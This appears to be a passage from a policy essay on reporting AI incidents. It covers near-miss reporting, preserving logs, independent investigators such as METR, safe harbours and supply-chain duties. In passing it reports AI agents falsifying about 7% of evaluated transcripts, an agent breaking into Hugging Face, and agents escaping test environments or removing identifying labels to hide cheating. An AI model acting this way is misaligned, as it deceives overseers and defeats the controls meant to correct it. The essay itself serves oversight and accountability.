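GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's message-board activity in May and its alerts in June and July would have been obvious candidates for such reports. An early report might have led another laboratory to check its tests, or a regulator to ask why OpenAI was about to resume its own tests.

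The main objection is that there could be too many reports. If one run in ten million crossed a boundary, a billion runs would produce 100 reports, which an agency could read. If one in 100,000 did, there would be 10,000 reports, and the serious cases could get lost among trivial ones. Gailmard and colleagues raised the same worry about broad reporting duties. A workable compromise might require a full report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment or defeats a security control, and only a quarterly count of lesser events. The reports would also need to stay confidential until developers had fixed the weaknesses described in them.

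None of this works without the evidence, so GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Storing years of agent runs would be expensive. Privacy is a weaker objection to storing internal tests than to storing a clinic's consultations, but it would be a real one for agents that read customers' email.

A company's log may not be accurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Companies therefore need a second record that the agents can't alter, and NIST and the security agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs in their guidance.

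GovAI also proposes making it easier to tell whose agent has done something. After the public learned that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, five more days passed before it learned whose agent it was. A label attached to the agent's traffic might have shortened that delay. But an agent that is hiding its cheating might remove the label, and criminals would, so labels would help more with accidents than with attacks.

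### Independent investigators, visiting or resident

METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows what a voluntary investigation can achieve. OpenAI originally gave the investigators two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a fuller set, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits for their analysis.

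OpenAI also set the scope, which left out the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's response and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR was allowed to describe these terms. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not vouch for it.

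David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and have to protect the relationship. METR acknowledges that its staff worried about deterring companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. I expect the effect to be strongest in what an investigator chooses to emphasise, where readers can't easily detect it.

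GovAI therefore proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A public agency with legal powers could investigate without a company's invitation, but it would need expertise that is scarce. Even METR had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Developers could also object that investigators would take up engineers' time during an emergency and see valuable trade secrets. Limiting the duty to a few serious cases a year would reduce both problems.

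Another approach is to have investigators in place before an incident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

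Resident evaluators could see events that affect no one outside the company, which victims' reports can't reveal. They could also examine alerts that staff dismissed, like the one OpenAI received on 27 June. But six people can't read billions of runs, so they will depend on good sampling and the company's own monitoring.

Anthropic compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't remove them. The AI companies chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. These arrangements are too new to show what happens when an evaluator wants to publish something seriously damaging. They would be much more convincing if a law guaranteed access and prevented a company from ending it after a critical report.

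### Protecting a company that reports early

A plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report exactly what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are therefore the most dangerous to write. A company's lawyers may advise engineers to write down less, which would harm safety as well as disclosure.

GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Before the 2026 incidents, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, in which developers pay in advance and get the money back in stages if they participate in good faith.

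A careless company could gain immunity just by filing a form. To limit this risk, the protection should leave victims free to sue and exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA's waiver for pilots does. A narrower protection could bar the report itself as evidence but still allow logs and witnesses. It could also waive the fine for a late or missing report if the company came forward before anyone else found the event.

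Suppose such a rule cut the cost of disclosure in the earlier example from $20 million to $10 million. Silence would then be cheaper only if the chance of getting caught was below one in six, down from one in three. This would encourage companies to disclose events that outsiders might discover, but would do little for those that would almost certainly stay hidden. A safe harbour therefore works best alongside evaluators or inspections that raise the chance of discovery.

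In September, OpenAI said it was developing a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment in training, testing and deployment. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover such events. A framework would at least give outsiders a written promise to hold OpenAI to, but OpenAI could change it if a disclosure would hurt the company.

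### Reports from the rest of the supply chain

Matias and Zhang argue that laws like the RAISE Act, which identify dangerous models by the money and computing power used to train them, miss the risks of agents. They would instead look at how much autonomy a system has, which tools it can use and where people use it. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, not just the largest developers, because developers can't observe how people use models with released weights.

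Spreading the duty to report creates new conflicts of interest. A hosting company may not want to report its best customer, and a clinic may not want to admit it installed a faulty tool. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

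Having more companies report could also lead to duplicate reports, or to none if each company assumes that another has already filed one. A small clinic also can't do the work of an AI laboratory. If it ran the note-taking tool on its own computer, a rule could reasonably require it to save the faulty draft, record the version and pass both on within a few days. The toolmaker would still have to find out why the second dose went missing.
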